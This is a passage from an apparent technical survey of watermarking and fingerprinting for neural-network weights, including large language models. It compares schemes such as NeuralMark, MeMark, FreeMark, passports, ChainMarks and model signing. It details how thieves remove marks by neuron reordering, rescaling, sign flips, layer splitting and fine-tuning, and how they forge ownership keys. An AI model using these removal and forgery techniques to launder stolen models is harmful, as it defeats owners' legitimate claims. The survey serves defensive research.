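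After the thief in those experiments ran three attacks that reconstruct the key, the ordinary patch still produced the secret label on 3% to 8% of the test images, while the patch with the extra training did so on about 98%. The noise limit can't fully explain this difference. An older scheme, ISSBA, had an almost equally tight limit of 0.0371, but after one of the attacks it produced the secret label only 4% of the time. Another, EW, had a limit three times looser and still produced the label 89% of the time after the same attack. The schemes' keys differ in size and form, so their limits are not strictly comparable.

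A tighter key is also easier to miss. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every input, the secret label appeared only 15% of the time. A thief could add the same noise to a stolen model's inputs to avoid being caught, but the model's ordinary accuracy would fall from 93% to 63%.

### Existence, place and content

A key may hide a mark's existence, location or content, and a scheme can hide one of these without hiding the others. Nobody can read a message in the 2017 scheme without the matrix, but a plot of the weights reveals that the message is there, and an attacker can try every layer. Encrypted data in the lowest bits would be just as unreadable and easier to find. Guo and colleagues' hidden network uses the same weights as the public one, so it has no separate location, and its secrecy depends on the permutation and on leaving no other traces in the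 file.

*MeMark* requires a secret input as well as secret positions, so that knowing the positions alone should not reveal the message. When the network processed other inputs, the bits at the correct positions matched the message 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 71.5% when a trained decoder replaced the units' own thresholds. Someone who obtained the positions and the decoder could therefore learn part of the message without the secret input.

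A thief who only wants to remove a watermark mainly needs to know where it is. If he doesn't, he has to alter many unmarked weights as well, or reorder the neurons so that the owner's recorded positions no longer match the marked weights.

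## Removing a watermark without knowing the key

A thief who cannot find a watermark can still change every weight that might carry it. This risks damaging the model, because its performance depends on some of those weights. A secret key protects against this attack only if the model becomes useless before the watermark becomes unreadable.

### The price of a blind attack

A rough calculation suggests how much the secret key protects the 2017 projection scheme's watermark from removal. Suppose the entries of the secret matrix have a standard deviation of 1, and every projection is on the correct side of zero, at the same distance m. A random change to the averaged weights of length r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) then shifts each projection by a random amount with a standard deviation of r.

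An attacker with the key can target all the projections at once. With 576 averaged weights and 256 bits, a change of length 0.9m brings every projection to zero, and a slightly longer one makes every bit wrong. A random change of the same length makes only about 13% of the bits wrong. An attacker without the key needs a length of about 6.6m to reach 44%, where the reading is hard to tell from coin tosses. This change is about seven times larger than the one needed with the key. A change that large may ruin the model, but a factor of seven is tiny by the standards of ciphers, and generating the matrix from a longer seed would not increase it.

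Overwriting is a more careful blind attack. The attacker embeds a second watermark with his own key, which pushes the weights in a nearly random direction relative to the first key. At the same time, he trains the model on its ordinary task, which repairs much of the damage. He needs to know the watermarking method and have suitable training data. *And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared nine weight-based and related schemes and listed overwriting as effective only against the 2017 scheme. It listed pruning and further training (fine-tuning) as effective against none.

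Embedding a second watermark does little damage to the first if the scheme uses only a few scattered positions. The small spiking network in *MeMark* has 32 secret positions among 32,768, so a second key of the same size would share an average of 0.03 positions with the first. When the researchers embedded a second mark, they could still read every bit of the first correctly. The model then carried two valid marks, which creates a dispute over ownership but does not remove the owner's evidence.

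The same researchers tested other blind attacks on a language model with 215 million weights. They made 20 copies, each with its own 64-bit mark, and accepted a mark if at least 51 bits were correct. Before any attack, an average of 59.4 bits were correct.

- Fine-tuning for 200 steps reduced the average to 58.3, and all 20 marks still passed.
- Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed no watermark bits.
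- Setting 90% of the weights to zero also changed no watermark bits, but the model's loss rose from about 5.05 to 46.2. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only 10.8, so the thief would have a readable mark in a useless model.

The fine-tuning result is less reassuring than the others, because 200 steps is short for a thief who plans to adapt and sell a model. The margin also depended on how long the owner spent embedding the mark. When the owner stopped after 1,200 steps instead of 2,000, fine-tuning reduced one of the 20 marks from 53 correct bits to 45, which is a failure.

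In distillation, the thief trains a new model to imitate the stolen one's outputs instead of copying its marked weights. In the small spiking network, 1,500 training steps produced a student with a loss of 2.447, against 2.442 for the original, and 53% of the student's watermark bits were wrong, about what chance would give. Distillation took little data and computing time for this network, which has one million weights, but it can take a great deal of both for a large language model.

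### Changing the weights but not the function

An attacker can avoid the trade-off between damage and removal by changing the weights in ways that leave every output the same. The simplest such change is to reorder the neurons.

Take the four weights from the earlier example, (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1), and suppose they connect four neurons in one layer to a single neuron in the next. With the key columns (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), their projections were −0.2 and 0.8, so the bits were 0 and 1. Now the attacker swaps the first and third neurons, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them. The network computes the same function, but the owner reads (0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1):

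- 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives the bit 1
- 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, which gives the bit 1

The first bit has flipped. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and the attacker can pick one at random.

Rescaling works in networks that use ReLU, a rule by which neurons pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Dividing the input to such a neuron by three also divides its output by three. The attacker can therefore divide the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by three and triple its outgoing weight, from 0.2 to 0.6, without changing the network's output. The two projections become 0.2 and 1.2, and the first bit flips again.

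Many networks also normalise each neuron's signal, which allows a third change. With incoming weights w, input x and bias b, the normalised signal is

γ(w·x + b − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are a stored mean and spread, and γ and β are learned numbers. If the attacker reverses the signs of γ, w, b and μ, the minus signs cancel and the signal stays the same. The four weights in the example all lead into the same neuron, so they become (−0.2, 0.1, −0.4, −0.1). The projections are then 0.2 and −0.8, and both bits flip.

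Yan and colleagues combined the three changes. Their program goes through the network layer by layer and draws a random order for the neurons, a random positive factor for each one, and a random sign for each one. It needs no data and no training. The attacker doesn't have to know which scheme the owner used, or even whether there is a mark. They tried it on nine schemes, in models that classified images, generated them or wrote captions for them. This table gives the share of wrong watermark bits for five of the schemes:

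| What the scheme reads | Rescaling | Reordering | Sign flips | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, with a secret matrix (2017) | 46.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 50.6% |
| Weights, with a trained reading network (*RIGA*) | 44.2% | 33.7% | 52.0% | 49.8% |
| Responses to secret inputs (DeepSigns) | 47.5% | 51.9% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Signs of the normalisation factors γ | 0% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
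| Pattern of pruned connections | 0% | 48.4% | 0% | 48.4% |

Across all nine schemes, the combined attack corrupted between 48.4% and 52.5% of the watermark bits without changing any model's score on its normal task. For the 2017 scheme, altering fewer than 10% of the neurons was enough.

The zeros in the table show which features survive rescaling or sign flips. Rescaling by a positive factor never changes a sign, so it doesn't affect a scheme that reads only signs. A scheme that reads which connections exist is immune to both rescaling and sign flips. But reordering alone corrupted 46.9% to 54.4% of the bits in eight of the nine schemes, because their keys refer to fixed positions. In *RIGA* it corrupted only about a third, so part of the watermark was still readable until the attacker added the other changes.

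The 66.3% figure is also far from random. The message was a phrase of 20 characters, or 160 bits, and random bits would differ from 50% by that much only about once in 20,000 readings. The sign flips had probably reversed most of the mark, so an owner could have recovered some evidence by inverting the reading, which would not have worked after the combined attack.

### Adding neurons and splitting layers

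A year later the same group attacked the shape of the network. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, added neurons that have no effect on the output. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero is the simplest kind, but an inspector can easily spot it and delete it. Two other kinds are harder to spot:

- A group of new neurons can share the same incoming weights, so that they all produce the same signal, and have outgoing weights that add up to zero.
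- Several neurons can replace an existing one. They share its incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights between them.

The attacker then rescales and shuffles the neurons to hide these relationships.

In the four-weight example, the attacker could add two neurons that produce the same signal and have outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Their effects cancel, but the owner now has six weights and key columns of only four entries, so the multiplication is impossible. If the owner discards the two smallest weights to make the sizes match, the remaining weights are (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, −0.5). Their projections are −0.4 and −0.2, so the second bit has flipped.

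Eight of the nine schemes could not process the altered models, so the researchers added a similar rule that discards the neurons with the smallest average weights. Even with this rule, adding fewer than 5% extra neurons in most cases raised the error enough for the owner's claim to fail. The scheme based on pruned connections resisted the attack better once it could handle the change in size.

If an attack only makes the reading program stop because a layer has the wrong size, the removal is weak, since a human expert would investigate. Yan and colleagues therefore also considered an inspector who knows exactly how the attack works. Starting from the first layer, this inspector looks for neurons whose incoming weights are proportional to one another, merges them, and deletes any whose outgoing weights cancel. The procedure removed all the added neurons, but none of the nine marks became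 readable, because the inspector could not tell how the attacker had rescaled the neurons. An inspector who also has the original marked model can work out the neurons' scale and order by comparing the two models.

*DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Segna et al., 2024) changes the shape of a network by splitting its layers. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, the attacker chooses a random matrix H and a second matrix H⁻¹ such that HH⁻¹ is the identity. He then replaces the layer with two, which multiply by AH and then by H⁻¹. The result is the same, but neither new layer contains A, and the attacker can choose the width of the connection between them. For layers that apply small filters to an image, he can instead surround each filter with a border of zeros.

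An inspector can undo both changes by multiplying the two matrices and trimming the border. A second version of the attack, designed for active inspectors, therefore merges H⁻¹ into the following layer and fills the borders with small random numbers. Neither step preserves the network's function exactly, because the merger skips the ReLU between the layers and the random numbers affect the output. To limit the damage, the attacker looks for layers likely to carry a mark. The frequency components of the weights fluctuated less in marked layers than in unmarked ones.

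In an image classifier with the 2017 watermark, the exact version of the attack left no readable message. The second version reduced the agreement with the owner's message from 99.9% to 41.3%, and the classifier's accuracy from 91.9% to 89.8%. Across 18 tests of different schemes and layers, the largest loss of accuracy was 3.7 percentage points. Many thieves would accept that loss, although the combined attack from 2022 had removed the same mark without reducing accuracy.

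An inspector who has the original A can try to calculate H from AH. Pegoraro and colleagues suggest that the attacker could respond by inserting more layers. The length of the key is irrelevant in all these attacks, because the attacker scrambles the weights before the owner can apply the key.

### Putting the neurons back in order

Reordering a model's neurons moves a mark without destroying it. An owner who kept a copy of the marked model can look for each neuron's new position and then read the mark as usual.

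*MeMark* tests this on a network with 128 channels, groups of signals that an attacker can reorder like neurons. The researchers shuffled all of them and adjusted the next layer to match, which changed the outputs by at most 0.0000029. Reading the watermark from the original positions then gave 14 wrong bits out of 32, a bit error rate of 0.438. To recover the order, they ran the suspect model and the retained copy on the same ordinary inputs and paired the channels that responded most alike. This took about 13 seconds and restored every bit. The procedure used neither the secret input nor the message, so it could not have fitted the channel order to the watermark.

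Realignment also worked when the attacker made other changes. When the attacker combined shuffling with fine-tuning or with pruning of up to 90%, the error rate after realignment was at most 0.031, which is one wrong bit. The researchers also duplicated every channel, halved the outgoing weights and shuffled all 256. The error rate was 0.562 before realignment and zero afterwards. In the larger language model, shuffling made all 20 marks fail, and realignment restored all 20. When the researchers aligned an unrelated model with the retained copy, the error rate stayed at 0.531.

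An attacker who expects realignment might try to make the channels harder to tell apart. When a shuffled model was fine-tuned to make its channels respond more alike, the procedure still matched 98.4% of them correctly. Plain fine-tuning disrupted the matching more, reducing it to 82.8%, though even then only one bit of the mark was wrong. The special attack therefore seems to have changed the model very little, so its failure is only weak evidence that realignment can resist a determined attacker.

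If nearly all the channels in a suspect model have close counterparts in the owner's copy after realignment, that is already strong evidence that one model came from the other. It does not show which came first, but a watermark key that the owner registered before releasing the model can help settle that question.

### Reading what the attacker cannot rearrange

The owner can also choose a quantity that stays the same when the attacker rearranges the weights. In a spiking network, for example, an attacker who rescales a layer must also rescale the firing thresholds to keep the outputs the same. *MeMark* reads each bit by comparing a neuron's state with its own threshold, so rescaling both together leaves the bit unchanged.

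Language models based on the transformer design offer another such quantity. Their attention mechanism decides how strongly each word should influence the others, using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. (This "key" has nothing to do with a secret key.) Only the product of the two matters for the attention scores. If the matrices were the single numbers 2 and 3, an attacker could change them to 10 and 0.6, and the product would still be 6. In general, the attacker can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C and W_K by the transpose of C⁻¹:

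(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q CC⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

*Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark based on this product. The mark is in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The owner calculates an invariant matrix A from some of the rows and the attention matrices, then picks 50 secret locations among the other rows and a secret permutation for each. The owner solves linear equations to find new values for some of the numbers at those locations, so that A multiplied by the permuted rows is close to zero. This requires no retraining.

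To read the mark, the owner repeats the multiplication with the secret permutations and with many random ones. A location counts as a match if the secret permutation ranks in the best 20%, and the owner needs at least 30 matches out of 50. If a wrong key has a one-in-five chance of matching at each location and the locations are independent, it will pass about seven times in ten billion. The effective key length is therefore about 30 bits, regardless of how many bits it takes to store the permutations.

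The researchers tested three models with between two and eight billion weights. Rounding the weights to 8 bits left every mark readable. Rounding to 4 bits did too, except in the multi-user version of the smallest model, where the detection rate fell to 84%. Pruning 10% of the neurons had almost no effect on detection, and pruning more than 30% badly damaged the models. After fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples, about 80% of the locations in the larger models still matched. From this they calculated a success rate of 99.96%, which again assumes that the locations are independent. If fine-tuning tends to spoil many locations together, the true rate would be lower.

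Although the attention product is invariant, the owner still has to restore the order of the coordinates in the embedding table first, by matching each one to the most similar one in the original table. This matching can undo a shuffle but not a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, which an attacker can also use in networks whose normalisation permits it.

Customers can also remove marks without a key by working together. If the owner gives each customer a differently marked copy, several customers can compare theirs to find the places where they differ, or average the weights. Guo and colleagues add noise to the unmarked rows so that a comparison doesn't reveal the marked ones. With one setting for the eight-billion-weight model, they could still identify the culprits after eight customers had averaged their copies. The marks became harder to read as the group grew, so the owner has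 to decide in advance how many colluding customers to guard against.

### A fingerprint with no key

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, do without a secret. They calculate a fingerprint from the weights that training has already produced, so an owner can use it on a model that is already in circulation. The fingerprint consists of two sets of numbers from the attention matrices in the first few layers:

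- the largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions
- the largest eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K, which measure how much it stretches the directions that it leaves pointing the same way

If the attacker reorders the model's coordinates with a permutation matrix P and also applies C as above, the first matrix becomes P(W_Q W_Kᵀ)Pᵀ. Reordering the axes does not change how much a matrix stretches space, so its singular values stay the same. The second matrix becomes Cᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)C⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. The proofs assume only that P preserves lengths and angles, so they also cover rotations.

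Fine-tuning and rounding change the fingerprint, but by Weyl's inequality, no singular value can move further than the largest singular value of the change in the weights. Eigenvalues have no equally simple limit, and a small change in the weights can move some of them a long way. In tests on models from the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B families, Zhang and colleagues found that the fingerprint still identified derived models after rounding, pruning and fine-tuning.

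The proofs do not cover every change that preserves the model's function. Models such as Llama multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned factor before it reaches the attention matrices. An attacker can double one of these factors and halve the corresponding row of each matrix, which changes the factors and the matrices but not the outputs. A verifier can correct for this by multiplying the factors into the matrices first, if the procedure includes this step.

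Because the fingerprint has no key, an attacker can calculate it as easily as the owner can. He could train the model to change its singular values while keeping its outputs, and check his progress after every step. Someone attacking a keyed watermark can't check his progress this way unless he has access to the owner's detector. An unkeyed fingerprint therefore has to be hard to change, and a test that includes only ordinary fine-tuning doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to change it deliberately.

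### What exposing the key adds

Comparing similar attacks with and without the key shows the value of secrecy most clearly. In one blind attack on *MeMark*, the attacker knew the method but not the key, and pushed all 32,768 candidate states towards their thresholds for 250 steps while training the model to keep its normal behaviour. On average, 6.25% of the watermark bits became wrong, and the model's loss rose by only 0.037. The owner could still verify all four marked models. As described earlier, an attacker who knew the positions and bits could flip every bit in the same number of steps.

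An attacker can get some of the same benefit from a related model. In the earlier experiment on restoring altered weights, the researchers also made a reference model by training the owner's public starting model on different text. Restoring 5% of the weights from it raised the share of wrong watermark bits from 11.9% to 27.5%, without increasing the loss on the normal task. Restoring 0.1% of the weights from the exact unmarked copy had done slightly less damage. The attacker needs no leak for this, only the public model and some training of his own. The owner in this experiment had trained privately for only 400 steps before adding the watermark, and longer private training would probably make the comparison less useful.

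Trigger-based marks can reveal part of their key through the model's behaviour. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. In earlier schemes, images with the owner's secret trigger produced lists very similar to one another and unlike those for normal images. An attacker with the encoder can search for a pattern that has this effect and use it as an approximate key to remove the mark.

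*ArmSSL* makes this search harder by spreading the marked images among the normal ones. During training, it pulls the marked images' lists towards the centres of several ordinary groups and reduces the overall difference between marked and normal images. The owner verifies the mark by comparing each image with and without the trigger, because the two versions produce unusually different lists in the marked encoder. Jiang and colleagues tested attackers who knew different amounts about the watermark and report that it remained robust. Such tests are more informative than a single blind attack because they can show how quickly the protection weakens as attackers learn more of the secret.

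## Forging an ownership claim

A thief who can't remove a watermark may still be able to claim the model. In the 2017 scheme, the owner chooses a key and then trains the weights until they give the right message with that key. The thief can take the finished weights and look for a key that gives his own message. This is much easier because he doesn't have to change the model.

### Fitting a key to a finished model

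Take the weights w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1) from the earlier example, and suppose that nobody has ever marked them. A forger who wants the message 1, 0 uses w itself as the first column of his key and −w as the second. The projections are:

- 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.22, which gives the bit 1
- −0.2² − 0.1² − 0.4² − 0.1² = −0.22, which gives the bit 0

A sum of squares is positive unless every weight is zero, so the trick works for any message and any model. A judge would notice a key made of copies of the weights, but the forger can easily avoid this by drawing every column at random and reversing all the signs in any column that gives the wrong bit. For example, the column (1, 1, −1, 1) has a projection of −0.2 and gives 0, while (−1, −1, 1, −1) has a projection of 0.2 and gives 1. An honest owner would be equally likely to draw either column, so the matrix on its own looks normal.

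More generally, the forger can minimise the loss that the owner used for embedding, but adjust the key instead of the weights. Yao and colleagues describe this attack, which in the earlier notation is

K′ = arg min_K E_R(K)

Here E_R is the embedding loss with w fixed and the forger's message in place of the owner's. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, ran the attack on an image classifier that already had a watermark of this type. It took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the classifier's training time, and used no training data. All 256 bits of the forged message read correctly. Both the forged bits and the owner's bits still read correctly after the classifier was fine-tuned for two other tasks, so a mark's surviving fine-tuning is not evidence of who embedded it.

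Trigger sets have the same weakness. Fan and colleagues chose ordinary images, assigned them random labels, and adjusted faint noise on each until the model gave the assigned label. This took about 100 seconds and worked for every image. After fine-tuning for one of the new tasks, the model still gave the assigned label for 27.8% of the forged images and 25.0% of the owner's.

They also state a more general result, that a forged key always exists if a model performs equally well whichever key a claimant presents. Their proof has the forger minimise the detection error, as above. This is a good guide to schemes with smooth reading rules, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find a forged key. Cryptographic hash functions make it possible for a scheme to have many false keys that nobody could find in practice.

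### A watermark that leaves the model alone

*FreeMark* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses key fitting as a watermarking method. The owner runs a finished model on chosen training images and records the average signals, f, in one layer. The owner then picks a message b and a random list of numbers μ, and uses gradient descent to find a matrix A that extracts b from μ. The secret key consists of A and the difference d = αf − μ, where α is a scaling factor.

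To test a suspect model, a verifier measures its signals, multiplies them by α, subtracts d and applies A. Suppose the original model's signals are f = (3, 1), with μ = (1, −2) and α = 1, so d = αf − μ = (2, 3). A copy of the model gives (3, 1) − (2, 3) = (1, −2), which equals μ, so applying A gives the right message. An unrelated model with signals (0, 4) gives (−2, 1), and applying A gives something else.

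The method does not reduce the model's accuracy, because the owner never changes the model. In the experiments, the owner's key extracted the 512-bit message without error from fine-tuned and pruned copies, while 47% to 52% of the bits were wrong for separately trained models. To test the method's security, the researchers tried 200 random keys on each model, and 40% to 60% of the bits were wrong. But instead of using a random key, a forger can run the published method on the stolen model with his own message and get a key that works as well as the owner's.

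The key can't show who made the model, because anyone who has the model can produce a key for it. The evidence of ownership has to come from the record held by a trusted third party, to whom the owner uploads the key. In *FreeMark*, this party stores the key safely and reads the watermark. In an ownership dispute, the name and date on the record would matter more than either task. If the owner instead deposited a copy of the model on the same day, the third party could compare it directly with the disputed model and reach much the same conclusion. However, the key takes up less space than a large model and doesn't disclose the weights.

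### Deriving the message from the key

NeuralMark makes keys hard to fit by deriving the message from a hash of the key matrix K. If a forger reverses one column to correct a bit, the hash changes completely, and he has a new message to match. He can't use gradient descent either, because he can't predict how a small change in K will change the hash.

Hashing the key would not be enough if claimants could choose which weights to read. Yao and colleagues describe a forger who uses the identity matrix as his key, so that each bit is the sign of one weight. If the matrix hashes to 1, 0, 1, 1, he looks for a positive weight, a negative one and two more positive ones, and claims that these are his secret positions. In a layer with thousands of weights, he can easily find 256 with the right signs. NeuralMark prevents this by using the hashed bits to select the weights as well, so the forger can't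 choose the positions separately.

Suppose a forger tries one new key, and each of the 256 bits read from the model matches his new message with a probability of one half. If the bits are independent, the chance of at least m matches is

2⁻²⁵⁶ × [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 256 − m)]

where C(256, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong. For m = 227, the sum in brackets is about 2¹²⁷, so the chance is about 2⁻¹²⁹. A forger who tried a trillion keys a second for a year would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴.

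An earlier version of the paper by Yao and colleagues sets the threshold at 88.28% of the bits and gives the chance of meeting it as less than 2⁻¹²⁸. This is slightly wrong, because 226 matches out of 256 (88.281%) are enough to pass, and the chance of at least 226 matches is about 2⁻¹²⁶. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 uses 88.29%, which requires 227 matches and makes the statement correct, though the difference has no practical importance.

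The assumption that each bit matches half the time matters more. The proof derives it from the randomness of the hash, but the hash also determines which weights the verifier reads. The message and the reading are therefore not independent, and a forger might find a type of matrix for which they match more often than chance. Raising the rate to 60% per bit would increase the chance of success with each key from 2⁻¹²⁹ to about 2⁻⁷⁸. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but neither the proof nor the experiments rule it out. The experiments covered only ten randomly forged watermarks, whose bits matched about 49% of the time.

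The bound also doesn't cover someone who has obtained the owner's key. NeuralMark partly addresses this by hashing the key together with a text such as the owner's name. A thief who learned the key could not substitute his own name without changing the message. The paper's experiments did not include this text.

### Two valid marks in one model

A thief who is willing to retrain the model can generate his own key, hash it and embed the resulting message. The calculation above doesn't apply to him, because he fits the weights to the key. In the experiments, the thief's mark was always recovered without errors.

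NeuralMark's filter helps preserve the owner's mark. Different keys select different weights, and after the usual four rounds of filtering, a thief's key should select only about one in 16 of the weights that the owner's key selects. The researchers tested this by embedding a second mark in an image classifier while adapting it to a new task. When they made the second mark's term in the loss 1,000 times stronger, they could still read all the owner's bits correctly, compared with 53.9% for the 2017 scheme.

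Higher learning rates did more damage to both the watermark and the model's accuracy. At ten times the lowest rate tested, 92.2% of the owner's bits were correct, and the model lost about two percentage points of accuracy. At 100 times the lowest rate, only 50.8% of the bits were correct, but accuracy fell to 75.2%. More filtering can lower the share of correct bits: at the middle rate, it was 94.9% after six rounds but only 89.8% after eight, because the owner had fewer weights to average.

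Yao and colleagues argue that the owner can still win a dispute over a model that contains both the owner's mark and a thief's. The owner gives a trusted verifier an earlier version that contains only the owner's mark. The thief can't produce a version that contains only his own mark, so the verifier can infer that his was added second.

This reasoning works only if the thief has failed to remove the owner's mark. The filter selects weights by their position, so reordering the neurons would scramble the extracted mark, as it does for other schemes with fixed positions. The thief could reorder them and then embed his own mark. Each side would then have a version in which only its own mark was readable, and the verifier would have to realign the neurons or look for evidence of which version came first.

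### Chained triggers

*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies hashing to trigger sets. The owner picks a secret seed and hashes it to produce a trigger that looks like random noise, then hashes that trigger to get the next one, repeating this perhaps 100 times. A forger can still adjust the noise in an image to get the label he wants, but the adjusted image will no longer be the hash of another trigger in his chain, so he has to try different seeds instead.

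The owner also can't choose the labels freely, because they come from the owner's "digital signature", written as a series of digits in which each possible digit stands for a class. The paper's example is a hash of the owner's name, which anybody can calculate. Creating a cryptographic digital signature would require the owner's private key.

To find out how many triggers a forger could match by luck, Choi and colleagues fed 10 million random inputs to a classifier with ten classes. It put 99.6% of them in one class and never used five of the others. A forger would therefore match roughly as many triggers as he has labels naming that one class. If his 100 labels are spread evenly over the ten classes, he will match about ten. The researchers calculate that the probability of his matching 14 or more is 2.5 × 10⁻¹², and suggest that 14 matches are enough to support a claim.

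But a forger's labels may not be evenly spread. If they behave like random digits, about 12% of names will give the favoured class at least 14 labels out of 100. A forger with such a name would pass with almost any seed, and a forger without one could add a middle initial or a company suffix and try again. The verifier therefore has to calculate the threshold separately for each claimant's labels, or set it much higher. A higher threshold is feasible for this classifier, because an average of 67% of the owner's triggers still worked after the attacks in the experiments.

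Choi and colleagues also recommend a low security level, with a threshold that lets a guessed seed pass with a probability between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁶, a forger would need to try about a million seeds, or 100 million runs of the model with a chain of 100 triggers per seed. The researchers ran a similar classifier more than 500 million times just to measure how often it used its rarest classes.

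A chain does have one advantage in court, because the owner can reveal it in stages. If the owner shows the last 20 triggers, nobody can work backwards to the earlier ones, so those remain secret for another dispute.

### Passports

Fan and colleagues took a different approach and made the model's accuracy depend on the key. They add passport layers, which multiply each signal by a scale factor γ and add a bias β. Both come from the layer's weights W and a secret set of numbers, the passport P:

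γ = average(W ∗ P_γ), β = average(W ∗ P_β)

The symbol ∗ stands for the same filtering operation that the layer applies to its normal input. The owner trains the model with the passport in place and can also write a signature into the signs of the scale factors. With a counterfeit passport, accuracy on a ten-class task fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

The owner can distribute the passport with the model, but every user then has the secret and the model runs about 10% slower. The owner can instead train the model to work both with ordinary public factors and with a private passport, and show the passport only in a dispute. Fan and colleagues also describe a version that adds a trigger set, so that the owner can check a suspect model through an interface before asking for its weights.

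The proof that nobody can forge a passport assumes what it needs to show, that the model performs badly with every forged passport. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that this assumption is false in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*. Their forger has all the weights except the passport and up to 10% of the training data. The forger replaces each passport layer with an ordinary layer and trains new values of γ and β, without looking for P.

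Simple training works poorly with so little data, because the scale factors rarely change sign. The attack therefore passes them through a small two-layer network and adds its output to the original factors, which makes sign changes easier. In one classifier with five passport layers, accuracy was 88.2% with the forged factors and 88.9% with the real passport, and 80% of the signature bits differed. In a larger classifier with 18 passport layers, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. The loss was greater on a harder task with ten passport layers, where accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.9%.

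The forger doesn't need the owner's training images. A passport forged with 10,000 other images from the same source reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the real one.

Passports make forgery harder than it is under the 2017 scheme, where fitting a key needs no data. A verifier could make it harder still by demanding the numbers P from which the published formula produces the forged factors. The forger would then also have to solve a set of linear equations, which might have no exact solution for some layers.

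### Showing which key came first

A hard-to-guess secret keeps a forger from finding a key that matches a model he can't change, but a thief can still train his own mark into a stolen copy. The owner then needs evidence that the original key existed before the thief had the model.

A dated commitment can provide this evidence. Before releasing the model, the owner commits to the key and message, for example by hashing them with random data, and gives the result to a trusted party that records the date. In a dispute, the owner reveals the key and message, and the judge checks that they match the commitment and that the key reads the message from the suspect model. A forger who fits a key after the release can only register it later. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) includes a dated commitment in its general definition of an ownership test and argues that this defeats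 watermark forgery because the judge can accept the earlier of two valid claims.

The owner has to register the key before anyone else can obtain the model. An employee who copied the model during training could embed a mark and register first. The registration date also proves only that the key existed by then, not that its holder made the model.

A dishonest claimant can exploit this by registering a claim that is likely to fit models nobody has built yet. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes this attack on fingerprints, which identify a model by its answers to chosen inputs. The claimant trains a model, looks for inputs that other models will probably answer in the same way, and registers them with a date. When another developer independently trains a similar model, the claimant accuses that developer of theft and cites the earlier date as evidence.

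The 2017 scheme resists this if the key is truly random, since such a key almost never matches an unrelated model. But many developers start from the same public model, and someone could fit a key to that model and register it. Fan and colleagues' forged keys survived fine-tuning, so this key would probably match many of the models that other developers later build from the public one. The verifier can detect the fraud by also testing the key on the public model, or prevent it by accepting only messages derived from a hash of the key.

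An early date and a key that is hard to fit therefore protect against different frauds, and a convincing claim needs both. *iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, combines them by having a registration authority choose the key. The authority draws 32 random hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits, and uses them to generate an encoder that scrambles text. The owner trains a language model to recover the original text, and in a dispute a judge sends scrambled prompts to the suspect model. A claimant can't fit a key to a finished model because the authority chooses the key. A thief could still register, receive a key and train the stolen model to respond to it, but his registration would have a later date than the owner's.

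The training history can also serve as evidence, since a thief usually has only the finished weights. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides training into stages and embeds a new watermark in each. Every watermark comes from a hash of the previous stage's weights and settings, so a forger has to construct a series of models that fit together. In their experiments, this took between 1.1 and 4 times as much effort as producing an honest proof. Because that margin is very small compared with 2¹²⁸, the argument for security is an economic one, that a rational thief won't spend more on a forgery than on training a model. The argument applies to marketplaces where nobody can sell a model without a valid proof, and Deng and colleagues exclude grey markets and internal theft.

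## Integrity marks hidden in the weights, compared with hashes and signatures

The simplest defence against tampering is a cryptographic hash of the weight file. The owner computes the digest once, and anyone who has the file can compute it again and compare. The method and the digest can both be public, so the checker needs no secret, but the digest has to be authentic. If an attacker can replace it along with the file, the comparison is worthless. A digital signature on the digest solves this.

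### Signing model files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program hashes every file in a release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and then signs the list of files and hashes. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

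The checker needs to know whose public key to trust. The format supports Sigstore, which ties signatures to login identities and records them in a log (*Sentry*, 2025). IBM tells users of its Granite models to check that the signature belongs to a particular IBM email address; without that check, a valid signature from a stranger would pass.

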